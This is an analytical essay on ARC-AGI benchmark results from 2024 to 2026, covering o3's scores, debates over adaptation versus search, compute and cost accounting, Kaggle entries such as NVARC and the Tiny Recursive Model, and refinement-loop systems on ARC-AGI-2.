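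### Chollet's case for adaptation

In his report on the test for ARC Prize, Chollet called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and said brute force alone didn't explain it. His main evidence was the record of earlier models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet and colleagues write that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between those years. Chollet concluded that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced o3's scores.

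Chollet's explanation treats an ordinary language model as a store of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves the matching program, and the model runs it on the input. This works well for familiar tasks but fails when no stored program fits. To solve a new task, a system has to combine stored pieces into a new program. Chollet thought that o3 did this in its chain of thought, which acts as a program written in plain language. He supposed that the model searched through many possible chains, with an evaluator judging which were promising.

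Chollet described two weaknesses in o3. A plain-language program can't be run on the examples the way Python can, so a model has to evaluate whether it is right, and that evaluation may fail on unfamiliar tasks. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled, so it couldn't learn to write and evaluate such programs by itself. He didn't consider o3 artificial general intelligence, partly because it failed some very easy tasks.

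Chollet said that his account of the mechanism was speculation. Mitchell reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought o3 might be a single language model producing one stretch of text, without any tree of alternatives. The token counts also fit badly with Chollet's claim that a task could take tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore an enormous number of paths. In the larger run a task did take about 57 million tokens, but these came from 1,024 attempts of about 56,000 tokens each. If the attempts were independent, no single search was longer than in the smaller run.

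### Pfister and Jud's case for search

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud worked at Lab42, a Swiss institute that had hosted ARC competitions in 2022 and 2023. They attributed o3's score to knowledge and computing power, which together allowed an effective search, and denied that it was due to intelligence.

Most of Pfister and Jud's argument concerns the test. They point out that a small, fixed set of grid operations can express all the elementary concepts that ARC uses. Every task therefore has the same structure, and the solver has to find the combination of operations that turns the inputs into the outputs. It doesn't have to work out how to represent the problem, which they consider the harder part of most real problems. Because the solver can check its rules on the examples, it can succeed by "massive trialling", which means generating a great many poor candidates and keeping the one that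 passes.

Pfister and Jud argue that this method has little use elsewhere. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and driving a car wrongly may cause an accident. A robot can practise in a simulation, but only if its makers already know enough about the situation to simulate it. They therefore wanted a test in which a system pursues varied goals in several unfamiliar worlds, such as a simulated gas planet in four dimensions, and never enters the same world twice.

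The argument about ARC's narrow structure is strong, and it applies to any system that scores well on the test, at any budget. The claim about o3 has much less support. Pfister and Jud didn't test the model but relied on its cost and on Chollet's guess that it explores an enormous number of paths. They also mention the score of 75.7% without asking whether massive trialling could explain it.

### The first 76 points and the last 12

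Choosing among six samples probably can't explain all of o3's advantage over GPT-4o. Even if o3 always picked a correct answer when it had one, scoring 75.7% with six independent samples would require it to be right in at least 21% of single attempts, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o had solved 5% when answering directly.

o3 could in principle have tested candidate rules within each attempt, but it had little room to do so. In most public tasks, the example grids contain roughly a thousand cells, about half of them in outputs. At about two tokens per cell, writing out a rule's predictions for all the examples would take about 1,000 tokens. An attempt of 56,000 tokens has room for perhaps 55 such checks if the model writes nothing else. o3 may have rejected many rules after looking at a few cells, but the number it could test is still tiny compared with the 407 million four-step chains that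 can be built from the functions in the 2020 program. A system that finds the rule among a few hundred candidates must be proposing good ones.

Greenblatt's results provide another test of Chollet's claim about GPT-4. The claim is too strong if it means that extra computation did nothing for such models, since it had already raised GPT-4o from 5% to 43%. But at Greenblatt's rate of about 2.7 points per doubling, going from 43% to 75.7% would take some 9 million programs per task, if the trend held that far. Even at only 100 tokens per program, that is 900 million tokens per task, compared with 335,000 for o3. Chollet was therefore right that something other than the budget had improved a great deal.

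The test can't show whether the improvement came from reasoning, knowledge, or practice on 300 ARC tasks. Under Chollet's 2019 definition, gaining points through more knowledge or practice doesn't make a model more intelligent. Pfister and Jud's objection about knowledge may therefore still apply to the first 76 points, though their objection about massive search does not. Chollet also reports that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could reach 81% on ARC-AGI-1's private set, so a high score on this version of the test was possible without a model like o3.

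The last 12 points came entirely from repetition and selection, because the model, its training and the length of its attempts were the same in both semi-private runs. Chollet took the higher score as evidence that performance on new tasks keeps improving with computation, at least up to that level. This is true of the whole system, and someone who needed the answers badly enough could pay for them. But the 1,024-sample run gives no evidence that o3 adapted better in any single attempt. Pfister and Jud's description of many trials and a search for the best one fits this gain reasonably well, although each trial was a long piece of reasoning. Mitchell first called the method brute force, but changed the term to "heuristic search" because a trained model was generating the candidates.

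### The tasks o3 failed

With 1,024 samples per task, o3 solved 366 of the 400 public tasks and failed 34, some of them easy for people. ARC Prize published the model's attempts and asked outsiders to study the failures.

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar (2024) found that a task's size, measured by the total number of cells in its example grids, was an important factor in how well models did. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks and struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 began to struggle at perhaps 4,096. In an earlier study, about ten online workers had tried each task, and their success didn't depend on grid size. o3 did better than the average worker on small tasks and worse on the largest.

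One reason may be that a language model receives the grid as a line of text. Two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart, and the answer itself can be 1,800 tokens long. In several of o3's failures, the answer clearly followed the right idea but skipped a row or was a grid of the wrong size.

To separate grid size from difficulty, Bober-Irizar doubled every row and column in 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved on the first try. The rules stayed almost the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged tasks. He couldn't repeat the experiment on o3 because he had no access to it. He suggested that ARC might overstate o3's progress because most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size can suddenly attempt most of the test. Earlier models may also have understood more rules than their scores showed.

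Some of the last 12 points could be corrections of copying errors on tasks whose rule o3 had already worked out. Suppose a model knows the rule and writes each cell correctly 99.8% of the time. It will get a full 30 by 30 grid completely right in only about one attempt in six. The mistakes will fall in different places, so the correct grid will be the most common one among a thousand attempts, and a vote will find it. With six attempts, the vote will often fail. Counting how often o3's wrong grids in the published attempts differed from the right one by only a few cells would help test this explanation.

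In *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025) combined several other models and methods and solved 9 of the 34 puzzles (26.5%) that o3 had failed at the high-compute setting. They counted a puzzle as solved if any one method solved it, so the figure overstates what a single system could have submitted. They also assumed that any program that passed a puzzle's examples was correct, although a wrong program can pass them. Still, on those nine puzzles, different approaches found answers that o3 had missed or failed to select in 1,024 attempts.

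### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored well below the preview on the same semi-private tasks. The settings below are levels of reasoning effort. The low and medium results come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and the others come from the foundation's comparison of reasoning systems later that year.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
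|---|---|---|
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% |
| o3, high | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| o3-pro, high | 59.3% | 4.9% |

The drop from 75.7% doesn't isolate the effect of reducing compute. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model had less test-time compute available than the preview, but also that it was a different model, that it could process images, and that OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products and hadn't trained it directly on ARC tasks. Any of these changes could have lowered the score.

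The released model's effort settings give a somewhat cleaner comparison. Going from low to high effort raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by about 20 points, and here the extra computation went into longer reasoning. But o3-pro, at $4.16 per task, cost about eight times as much as o3 at high effort and scored slightly lower, although the difference is well within sampling error. ARC Prize also found that on tasks o3 solved at both medium and high effort, the high setting used more tokens to reach the same answers.

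Within a single setting, longer attempts were more often wrong. A model tends to spend more tokens on harder tasks, and it fails more of those, so the pattern doesn't mean that thinking longer did harm.

An unfinished run can also distort a score. In the first attempt to test the high setting, o3 returned only 37 of the 100 answers, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the quick answers came mostly from easier tasks, and warned that the score would fall as more answers came in. The score later fell to 60.8%. The medium score of 53% is also affected, but less, because o3 failed to return 7 of its 100 answers and ARC Prize counted them as wrong.

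On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored about 3% at medium effort. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. Wind's hand-written program from 2020 had scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. o3's lead over it therefore shrank from 36 points on the first test to just over one point on the second, or about two tasks. Chollet had predicted in December that o3 might score below 30% on the new test even with high compute. The released model scored far lower, but his prediction was about a different model.

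This result counts against the broadest version of Chollet's reading. He had described guided search as a way to build systems that can adapt to "arbitrary tasks", and such a system should score more than 3% on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. The result doesn't show that o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 was fake, because a model may be able to work out a single new rule but fail when several rules interact.

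### Cost becomes part of the result

ARC Prize changed its reporting rules in the same report that announced o3's scores. Because systems could now run on such different budgets, it made efficiency a required metric and began publishing the total cost and cost per task beside each score. When it updated its leaderboard in spring 2025, the chart showed only systems that had cost less than $10,000 to run. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the 87.5% run had disappeared from the chart. By the middle of that year, ARC Prize was calling accuracy scores without costs "marketing, not science" and arguing that every benchmark report and model card should give both, because developers can buy extra accuracy.

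A cost figure would have tempered many reactions to the 87.5%, but cost is an incomplete measure of compute. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison, the preview with six samples cost $200 per task and the released o3 at high effort cost $0.50, a ratio of 400. At the price that ARC Prize adopted in December 2025, the preview's cost falls to about $27 and the ratio to 54. Neither ratio shows how much more computation the preview used. Cost also doesn't show whether a model made a few long attempts or many short ones. Readers can tell that o3's larger run consisted of more attempts of the same length only because ARC Prize also published the numbers of samples and tokens.

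## Competition entries under a fixed hardware limit

ARC Prize revised its cost estimates for o3's runs twice, although nothing about the runs had changed. Its yearly competition on Kaggle avoids this problem by giving every entry the same chips for the same number of hours. But the rules don't limit how much computing a team does beforehand, and the leading entries of 2025 depended on doing a lot of it.

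### The Kaggle rules

In the 2025 ARC Prize competition, each entry had 12 hours on four L4 chips, or six minutes on all four for each of 120 tasks. Chollet and colleagues put the winner's cost at $0.20 per task, or $24 for all 120. An entry is a notebook that runs on Kaggle's machines without internet access, so it can't call GPT, Claude or any other model hosted on its maker's servers. It can use a model with published weights if the model fits on the chips and its licence allows sharing. Under the 2026 rules, ARC Prize gives teams their official private scores only after they have published their code.

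The time limit rules out most long reasoning. The o3 preview generated about 335,000 tokens per task in its smaller run, and to match that in six minutes, an entry would have to generate about 930 tokens per second. NVIDIA, whose researchers won in 2025, says that long chains of thought, tool use and agents didn't fit within the time limit.

Teams can also use the leaderboard to improve their entries. A team may submit once a day, according to McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). The 2025 competition ran from 26 March to 3 November, so a team could have tried more than 200 versions on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize awards prizes based on scores on the private set, which limits how much this feedback can help.

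The ARC-AGI-2 track's limit of 12 hours on four L4 chips seems to have carried over to 2026, since *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a paper from that year, describes it. ARC Prize also provides a larger chip, the RTX 6000, but only for ARC-AGI-3. It offers entrants a template that runs GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, but the model runs so slowly even on this chip that ARC Prize advises them not to rely on it for every decision.

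### NVARC

The 2025 winner, NVARC, was a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They did the slow reasoning before the contest and used it to produce training data. According to NVIDIA, their pipeline broke puzzles down into concepts and generated new ARC-style puzzles in stages, using progressively stronger open-weight language models. Sorokin and Puget then fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run fast on the contest's chips. NVIDIA writes that the final models only had to recognise and adapt patterns, not carry out a full program search.

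During the contest, NVARC used test-time training on each puzzle's examples. Because three examples are very few to train on, systems of this kind usually make altered copies of a task by rotating, mirroring and recolouring its grids. In a mirrored copy of the introduction's invented task, colours would spread to the left, and in a recoloured copy a green cell might block them instead of a grey one. The model trains on many such copies. It can also answer several altered copies of the new input, and the system then undoes the alterations and compares the answers. ARC Prize (2025) describes NVARC's final entry as an ensemble of a model trained in this way and components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network.

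NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set, or about 29 tasks out of 120. The standard error is about four points. The second- and third-place teams, which scored 16.53% and 12.64%, also refined their answers or their models during the test.

This score doesn't separate what the model learned from synthetic puzzles from what it learned during the contest. A result on the easier ARC-AGI-1 suggests that computation during the test can raise scores substantially. The developer N8python reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a model with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks when it gave a single answer without further training. It solved 47.75% with test-time training, 128 candidate answers from altered copies of each task, and two guesses. The gain comes from both training and answer selection, so it doesn't show how much the weight updates alone contributed.

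A model may also need a lot of earlier practice before it can learn a puzzle from three examples. NVARC's synthetic puzzles resemble the strategy described in *ARC-AGI-3*, in which a model trains on invented tasks until little in the test is new to it. Chollet and colleagues argue that hidden tasks don't fully protect against this, because if the public and hidden tasks are too similar, a model can overfit to the general kind of task without seeing any of the hidden ones. NVIDIA's account of NVARC suggests that preparation made the hidden puzzles much more familiar, although the company says that scale and memorization can't solve ARC. The preparation was still far from complete, since NVARC failed about three-quarters of the hidden puzzles.

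### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the competition's 2025 paper prize. It has 7 million parameters, and NVARC's main model has more than 500 times as many. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM starts with a grid, a first guess at the answer, and a scratchpad of numbers called a latent state. In each round, it updates the scratchpad several times using the grid and its current answer, then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. It runs for up to 16 rounds, so a later round can correct an earlier mistake. The same small network performs every update.

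Running a network repeatedly takes a lot of computation even when the network is small. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, counted how many times such models run their layers. TRM has two layers. Within one round, it updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once, and it does all of this three times. The number of passes through a layer is therefore

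$$3\times(6\times 2+2)=42.$$

Sixteen rounds make 672 passes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared this with an ordinary eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which needs only eight passes. Each of TRM's layers has about 3.5 million parameters, so 672 passes take roughly as much arithmetic per grid cell as one pass through a model with 2.4 billion parameters. (This estimate leaves out the cost of comparing cells with each other.)

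Voting multiplies the computation again, because TRM normally answers 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, each on a padded grid of 900 cells, and chooses the most common answers. By the same estimate, this takes about as much arithmetic as running half a million tokens through NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model. McGovern had to cut the number of copies to 256 or 512 for the contest.

Repeated passes help less on ARC than on some other puzzles. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained TRM, it solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary transformer, which used one eighty-fourth of the computation per answer. On Sudoku, TRM scored 87.4% and the transformer scored 18.3%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also ran their own recursive model for more rounds at test time than in training, which helped most on Sudoku and arithmetic but had little effect on ARC. Sudoku requires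 a long series of deductions from known rules, whereas the hard part of an ARC task may be finding the rule, in which case more computation on a single grid would not help much.

The ARC-AGI-2 results for TRM also vary a lot between training runs. The original paper reported 7.8% on the public evaluation set, McGovern's copy reached 10%, and the version that Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained reached 2.5%. The last two scores correspond to 12 and 3 tasks out of 120.

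TRM uses a task's examples only during training, when each altered copy of each task gets its own embedding, a list of numbers that comes to represent the copy's rule. TRM therefore needs more training before it can attempt a new task. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde objects to calling TRM a 7-million-parameter model because its embeddings contain more than 100 million further weights. That seems right. McGovern trained TRM on 1,280 tasks, and with 1,000 copies of each and 512 numbers per embedding, the embeddings would contain about 655 million weights.

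### Work done before the test

TRM could not reach its reported scores under the contest's limit. Its full training takes about 48 hours on four H100s, and McGovern estimates that an H100 does about eight times as much arithmetic as an L4. The contest therefore allows only about one thirty-second of that computation. To work within this limit, McGovern trained TRM on public tasks in advance and used the contest to continue training on the examples of the hidden tasks. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

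| | Before the contest | During the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Four H100s | Four L4s |
| Time | About 48 hours | At most 12 hours |
| Training steps | About 750,000 | 12,500 |
| Examples per step | 768 | 384 |
| Examples processed | 576 million | 4.8 million |

The model processed less than 1% of its training examples during the contest. The entry scored 6.67% on the semi-private set, or 8 of 120 tasks.

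The contest's full allowance of 48 L4 chip-hours equals six hours on one H100, by McGovern's conversion. Any team that trains for longer than that in advance does most of its computing outside the limit. McGovern's advance training took 192 H100-hours, which would cost about $580 at $3 per hour, compared with $24 for a contest run at the price ARC Prize reports. Dividing both costs among the 120 hidden tasks would raise the cost per task from $0.20 to about $5.

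Even the $5 figure excludes McGovern's other training runs, the design of TRM and the labour of the people who wrote the public puzzles. The ratio of preparation to testing is probably much higher for NVARC, because the team started from an existing 4-billion-parameter model and used language models to generate its synthetic puzzles.

A model with all this preparation may still need to learn during the test. In trials on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, McGovern kept a trained TRM's network fixed and trained only the embeddings for new tasks, and the model scored close to zero. The best results came from updating the whole network, so the model couldn't handle the new tasks just by selecting skills it already had. On this evidence, the short training during the contest was essential, even though it was less than 1% of the total training.

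More advance training doesn't reliably raise the score either. McGovern entered two other versions of TRM. One was trained for twice as long on a somewhat larger set of puzzles and scored 4.25%. The other was trained for ten times as many passes through only 230 tasks, mostly hard ones, and scored 1.27%. The first version's score differs from the original's by about three tasks, which could be chance. The second result suggests that a model gains more from training on varied puzzles than from repeating a few.

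CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, shows what a system can do without advance training. For each puzzle, it trains a separate network of 76,000 parameters from random weights, using no other data. According to Chollet and colleagues, it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics chip, and scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Nearly all of its computation would therefore count towards a limit on test-time hardware. NVARC had a similar allowance, 24 minutes on one L4 per task, and scored six times as high on ARC-AGI-2. Preparation probably explains much of the difference, although the two systems also use different methods. CompressARC's designers did build some prior knowledge about grids into the network.

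A limit on inference leaves a team free to spend as much as it likes on training, synthetic data and design. The contest measures how well a prepared system performs with little computation, which is useful to anyone who wants to run such systems cheaply. It doesn't measure how much preparation a system needs, which Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence takes into account.

### Three very cheap systems from 2026

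Several systems from 2026 cost far less per task than NVARC. Their stated costs cover different things, so ranking them by price would be misleading.

| System | Score on public tasks | Stated cost | Prepared or built in | Done during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | $0.0007 per task, without training | Training on public, synthetic and private puzzles | Stores information from the examples in memory |
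| 67-cent transformer | 44% on ARC-AGI-1 | $0.67 in total, including training | Grid coordinates, rules for altering tasks | Learns all its weights from ARC puzzles |
| AlexNot | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 | $0.000035 per task | A symbolic language for describing rules | Searches for a rule that fits |

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters from the AI company Pathway. The model was trained on ARC-style puzzles, including large synthetic collections and some private examples, but not on the evaluation tasks. Its weights stay fixed during the test. It reads a task's examples one after another and updates its memory, which then guides repeated computation on the new input. Co-authors from outside Pathway tested the system without access to its weights and got the same score.

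BDH-CQ picks up some information during the test, but it often can't extend a rule far beyond the examples it sees. Engdahl and colleagues created new puzzles after they had finished training the model. In some of these, the examples defined a new mapping from one set of colours to another, and the model applied it correctly in all 96 tests. When it had to sort eight bars by height after seeing examples with only two to four, it got 1 of 24 right. In a follow-up on 24 inputs with eight bars, it got none right with short examples and 13 right when one example also had eight bars.

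Engdahl and colleagues calculate the cost of $0.0007 from 0.85 seconds on an H200 chip at $3 per hour. Elsewhere in the paper, they give $0.0027 per task for a run that solved the same 118 of 400 tasks, without explaining the difference. Neither cost includes training.

The 67-cent transformer, built by mvakde, has eight layers, starts with random weights and trains for about an hour and a half on a single RTX 5090, a consumer chip. The training data include public ARC puzzles and the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not the answers the model must predict. The 67 cents cover both training and answering all 400 tasks, or less than $0.002 per task.

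If training counted for both systems, BDH-CQ would probably be more expensive. At $0.0007 per task, answering 400 tasks costs $0.28, which is 39 cents less than the total for mvakde's transformer. Those 39 cents would pay for only eight minutes of training on an H200. At $0.0027 per task, answering alone costs $1.06, more than the transformer's total. But mvakde's system is cheap only when it has 400 tasks to answer at once. Answering a single new puzzle would require paying for nearly the whole training run, whereas BDH-CQ could do it for a fraction of a cent.

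Critics objected that training on all the test tasks together was unrealistic and that dividing the cost among them hid the price of training. mvakde accepted part of the criticism and now reports the total cost and compares the model only with similar systems. When the model trained on each task separately, its score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. More than half of the 44% therefore depends on what the model learns from other tasks, even though all its learning happens during the 67-cent run.

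The design also includes some knowledge about the test. mvakde gave the model three coordinates for each cell instead of a single position in a line of text. With only a single position, the score fell to 24%, as it did without a separate embedding for each task. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) went further by treating grids as images. Its vision model, trained only on ARC data and then trained further at test time, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. These results fit Bober-Irizar's finding that language models struggle to perceive large grids. A designer can raise a model's score without adding compute by representing the grid better.

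mvakde doubts that spending more would help for long. When a reader on Hacker News asked whether a budget of $67 would bring major benefits, mvakde answered that the gains seemed to be logarithmic and to level off eventually. The model's separate runs did solve different tasks, and together they covered 55% of the set. That figure is coverage, so it overstates what a single entry could score.

AlexNot, a symbolic search, is the cheapest of the three. At its self-reported $0.000035 per task, all 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks would cost less than half a cent, and its score of 13.33% corresponds to 16 solved tasks. That cost excludes the work of deciding which operations the search can use. A developer on Hacker News, kofdai, describes another symbolic ARC solver as 26,000 lines of Python that search combinations in a specially designed language, and considers the design of that language the real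 human contribution. Neither training compute nor test-time compute measures this design work, which is the main input to such a system.

AlexNot's result on public tasks is weak evidence of how it would do on hidden ones, because its developer could study the public tasks. The 2020 search program did much worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. An entry that combined AlexNot with NVARC was tested on hidden tasks and reportedly scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score of 24.03%, but the leaderboard uses the semi-private set and the winning score comes from the private set. Results can differ between the two sets. For MindsAI, which placed third in 2025, ARC Prize lists 12.64% on the private set but mentions 15.42% elsewhere, which may be the team's leaderboard score. Part of the 7.5 points could therefore come from the change of test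 set.

ARC Prize also counts these systems' costs unequally. According to Engdahl and colleagues, its leaderboard lists TRM at $1.76 per task because TRM has to train on the tasks it will answer. For a model trained earlier, the listed cost covers only answering. mvakde therefore wants separate charts for models with extensive advance training, which could make the test tasks familiar without adding to the listed cost. Separate charts would be fairer than a single ranking, but they would still not show how much human design went into each system.

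### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize is running three tracks in 2026: one for ARC-AGI-2, one for ARC-AGI-3 and one for papers. Submissions close on 2 November, papers are due on 8 November, and the foundation plans to announce the final results on 4 December. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists a $150,000 bonus for the first eligible entry to reach 85% on the private set. This is the last year the foundation will use ARC-AGI-2 for an official Kaggle competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists a $700,000 grand prize for the first agent to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

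The ARC-AGI-3 track also has two milestone prizes for teams that publish their work before the end. ARC Prize (2026) announced three winners for the first, which closed on 30 June:

| Place | Entry | Model | How it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | The Duck, by Tufa Labs | Qwen 3.6 27B | Writes and runs Python code to examine the game and choose moves |
| 2nd | Reki | Gemma-4-31B | Looks at images of the game, writes a short plan and picks up to four moves |
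| 3rd | forge, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad | Gemma-4-31B | Works like Reki, with optional tools for comparing possible moves |

All three run general-purpose models, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, on the contest's hardware. The models have around 30 billion parameters, several times as many as NVARC's. The teams didn't have to pay for the models' original training, which doesn't count towards the contest's limit.

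The winners differ in how much they built by hand. Reki has fixed rules that favour clicks on small shapes in rare colours and stop it from clicking on kinds of object that never respond. Murad gave forge several optional tools, including one that generates possible moves and another that chooses among them, but forge scored best with all of them switched off. Murad also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score. Tufa Labs reports that hand-made tools hurt its agent's performance, and attributes its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text.

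## ARC-AGI-2 scores and the falling cost per task

NVARC won the 2025 Kaggle competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. Commercial models face a much looser limit of $10,000 for a whole test, and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think cost about $9,300 to run. Even if such a run provides little evidence about adaptation, its score may be a useful forecast, provided that cheap systems tend to reach the same score soon afterwards. ARC-AGI-2 is a good place to check this because its best scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in mid-2026, and ARC Prize published costs during that period.

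### Scores and costs from 2025 to 2026

The table covers only semi-private tasks. Most rows come from a leaderboard snapshot of 3 February 2026, reproduced in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Deep Think come from Vahdati and colleagues.

| Listed | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
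| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| By 3 February 2026 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| By 3 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| 3 February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
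| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, later version | 84.6% | $13.62 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes its cost as slightly higher than that of earlier leaders. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 also scored above 90%, at a "negligible" cost per task. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of up to 95.8% for later models. These descriptions of cost are too vague to use in calculations, so the comparisons below stop at February 2026.

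For each expensive result, a much cheaper system soon achieved a similar or higher score. Poetiq scored 54% at 16 times the cost per task of GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9%, a difference of about one task out of 120. Claude Opus 4.6 came within about five tasks of Land's score for less than a tenth of the cost, and the later Deep Think beat it by 12 points for about a third of the cost.

Some of the dollar amounts are provisional because ARC Prize used Gemini 3 Pro's price for a model that was not yet on sale, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. That model was probably the Deep Think preview.

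### How a refinement loop works

Poetiq, an AI start-up, wrote software that calls Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly and improves the answer between calls, without training a new model. ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop and made it the theme of its report on 2025. Chollet and colleagues describe a loop as turning one program into a slightly better one, using feedback on how well the current one does. The system generates candidate programs, checks them against the task's examples, passes the results back, and repeats until one reproduces every example.

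In the invented task from the introduction, where colours spread to the right until grey blocks them, a model might first propose a program that fills the whole row. That works on Example 1, but on Example 2 it colours a cell to the left of the 3 that should stay black. The loop returns this error to the model, which changes the program to fill only to the right. This version runs over the grey cell in Example 3, so the model adds a rule that grey blocks the fill. The third program passes all three examples. A system that only draws independent samples would have to write that program from scratch, without feedback from the first two attempts. But the loop stops as soon as the examples pass, so it can still submit a program that fails on the new input.

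The candidates can be plain-English instructions instead of code. Jeremy Berman's early loop, from 2024, evolved Python functions, and a later one evolved English instructions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) reports that the Python loop scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $29 per task and the English one 79.6% at $8.42. Berman also used a newer model for the later loop, so the improvement isn't due to the procedure alone.

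Poetiq's result allows a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task by itself and 54% at about $31 inside the loop. The loop therefore added 23 points and raised the cost 38-fold, a gain of about 4.4 points per doubling of cost. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 inside the loop, at about $60 per task. According to ARC Prize, external loops began to help this much only with the models of late 2025, and they still require a model that knows the subject well.

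Moghe and Chin's experiment suggests that most of a loop's gain comes from the initial pattern-finding and program-testing, with less from further exploration after a program fails. They used one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, with its long reasoning mode off and no training on ARC puzzles beyond whatever it had already seen. Answering directly, it solved 15.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They then had five copies of the model study the examples and describe patterns in words, while another agent turned these notes into a Python program and tested it. This raised the score to 57.5%, at $0.25 per task. In a third version, the agent could also have new copies study the examples when its program failed. This version scored 67.25%, at $0.62 per task.

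Letting the agent repair a failing program contributed little. When Moghe and Chin removed that feedback from the second version, the score fell by only 0.75 points, while sending out new explorers added almost 10. A model that has misread the puzzle gains little from repairing a program based on that misreading, and does better to look at the examples again. The tasks are public, so the absolute scores may be too high, but the compared versions used the same model and tasks.

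### Land's 29 candidates

Land, an independent researcher, concluded from his own trials that refinement could do harm. He tried one setup in which each pass wrote hints for the next, and another that split the work into stages. He dropped both because the candidates became too similar, though he didn't compare either setup with independent candidates at equal compute. His final system generates up to 29 candidates separately and uses its remaining compute to choose among them.

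The candidates come from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and they approach the task in different ways:

- Eight reason about the grids as text.
- Ten look at a picture of the grids.
- Eleven write code.

If the first eight candidates agree strongly, the system stops there. Otherwise it generates the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each reads every candidate's reasoning and gives two points to its first choice and one point to its second. The two grids with the most points become the system's two guesses.

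Land published a full breakdown of his run on the public tasks, which contain 167 new inputs in total. The percentages here are shares of those inputs, so they differ slightly from the per-task score.

| | Inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate was right | 144 | 86% |
| The system's guesses were right | 128 | 77% |
| A majority vote would have been right | 120 | 72% |

The judges therefore recovered some correct answers that a vote would have missed, for 13% of the total cost. In one case, 12 candidates gave one wrong grid and eight gave another, and the judges picked the only correct candidate. In another, they combined parts of several wrong answers into a correct one. But they also rejected a correct answer 17 times. In one of those tasks, water flows downward in all the examples, and the new input adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges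 favored those answers.

Using different kinds of candidates also helped. Of the 130 inputs that got all 29 candidates, six were solved only by picture-based candidates, seven only by code-writing candidates, and two only by text-based candidates. o3's 1,024 samples all came from one model and, as far as is publicly known, one way of presenting the task, so they were more likely to fail in the same ways.

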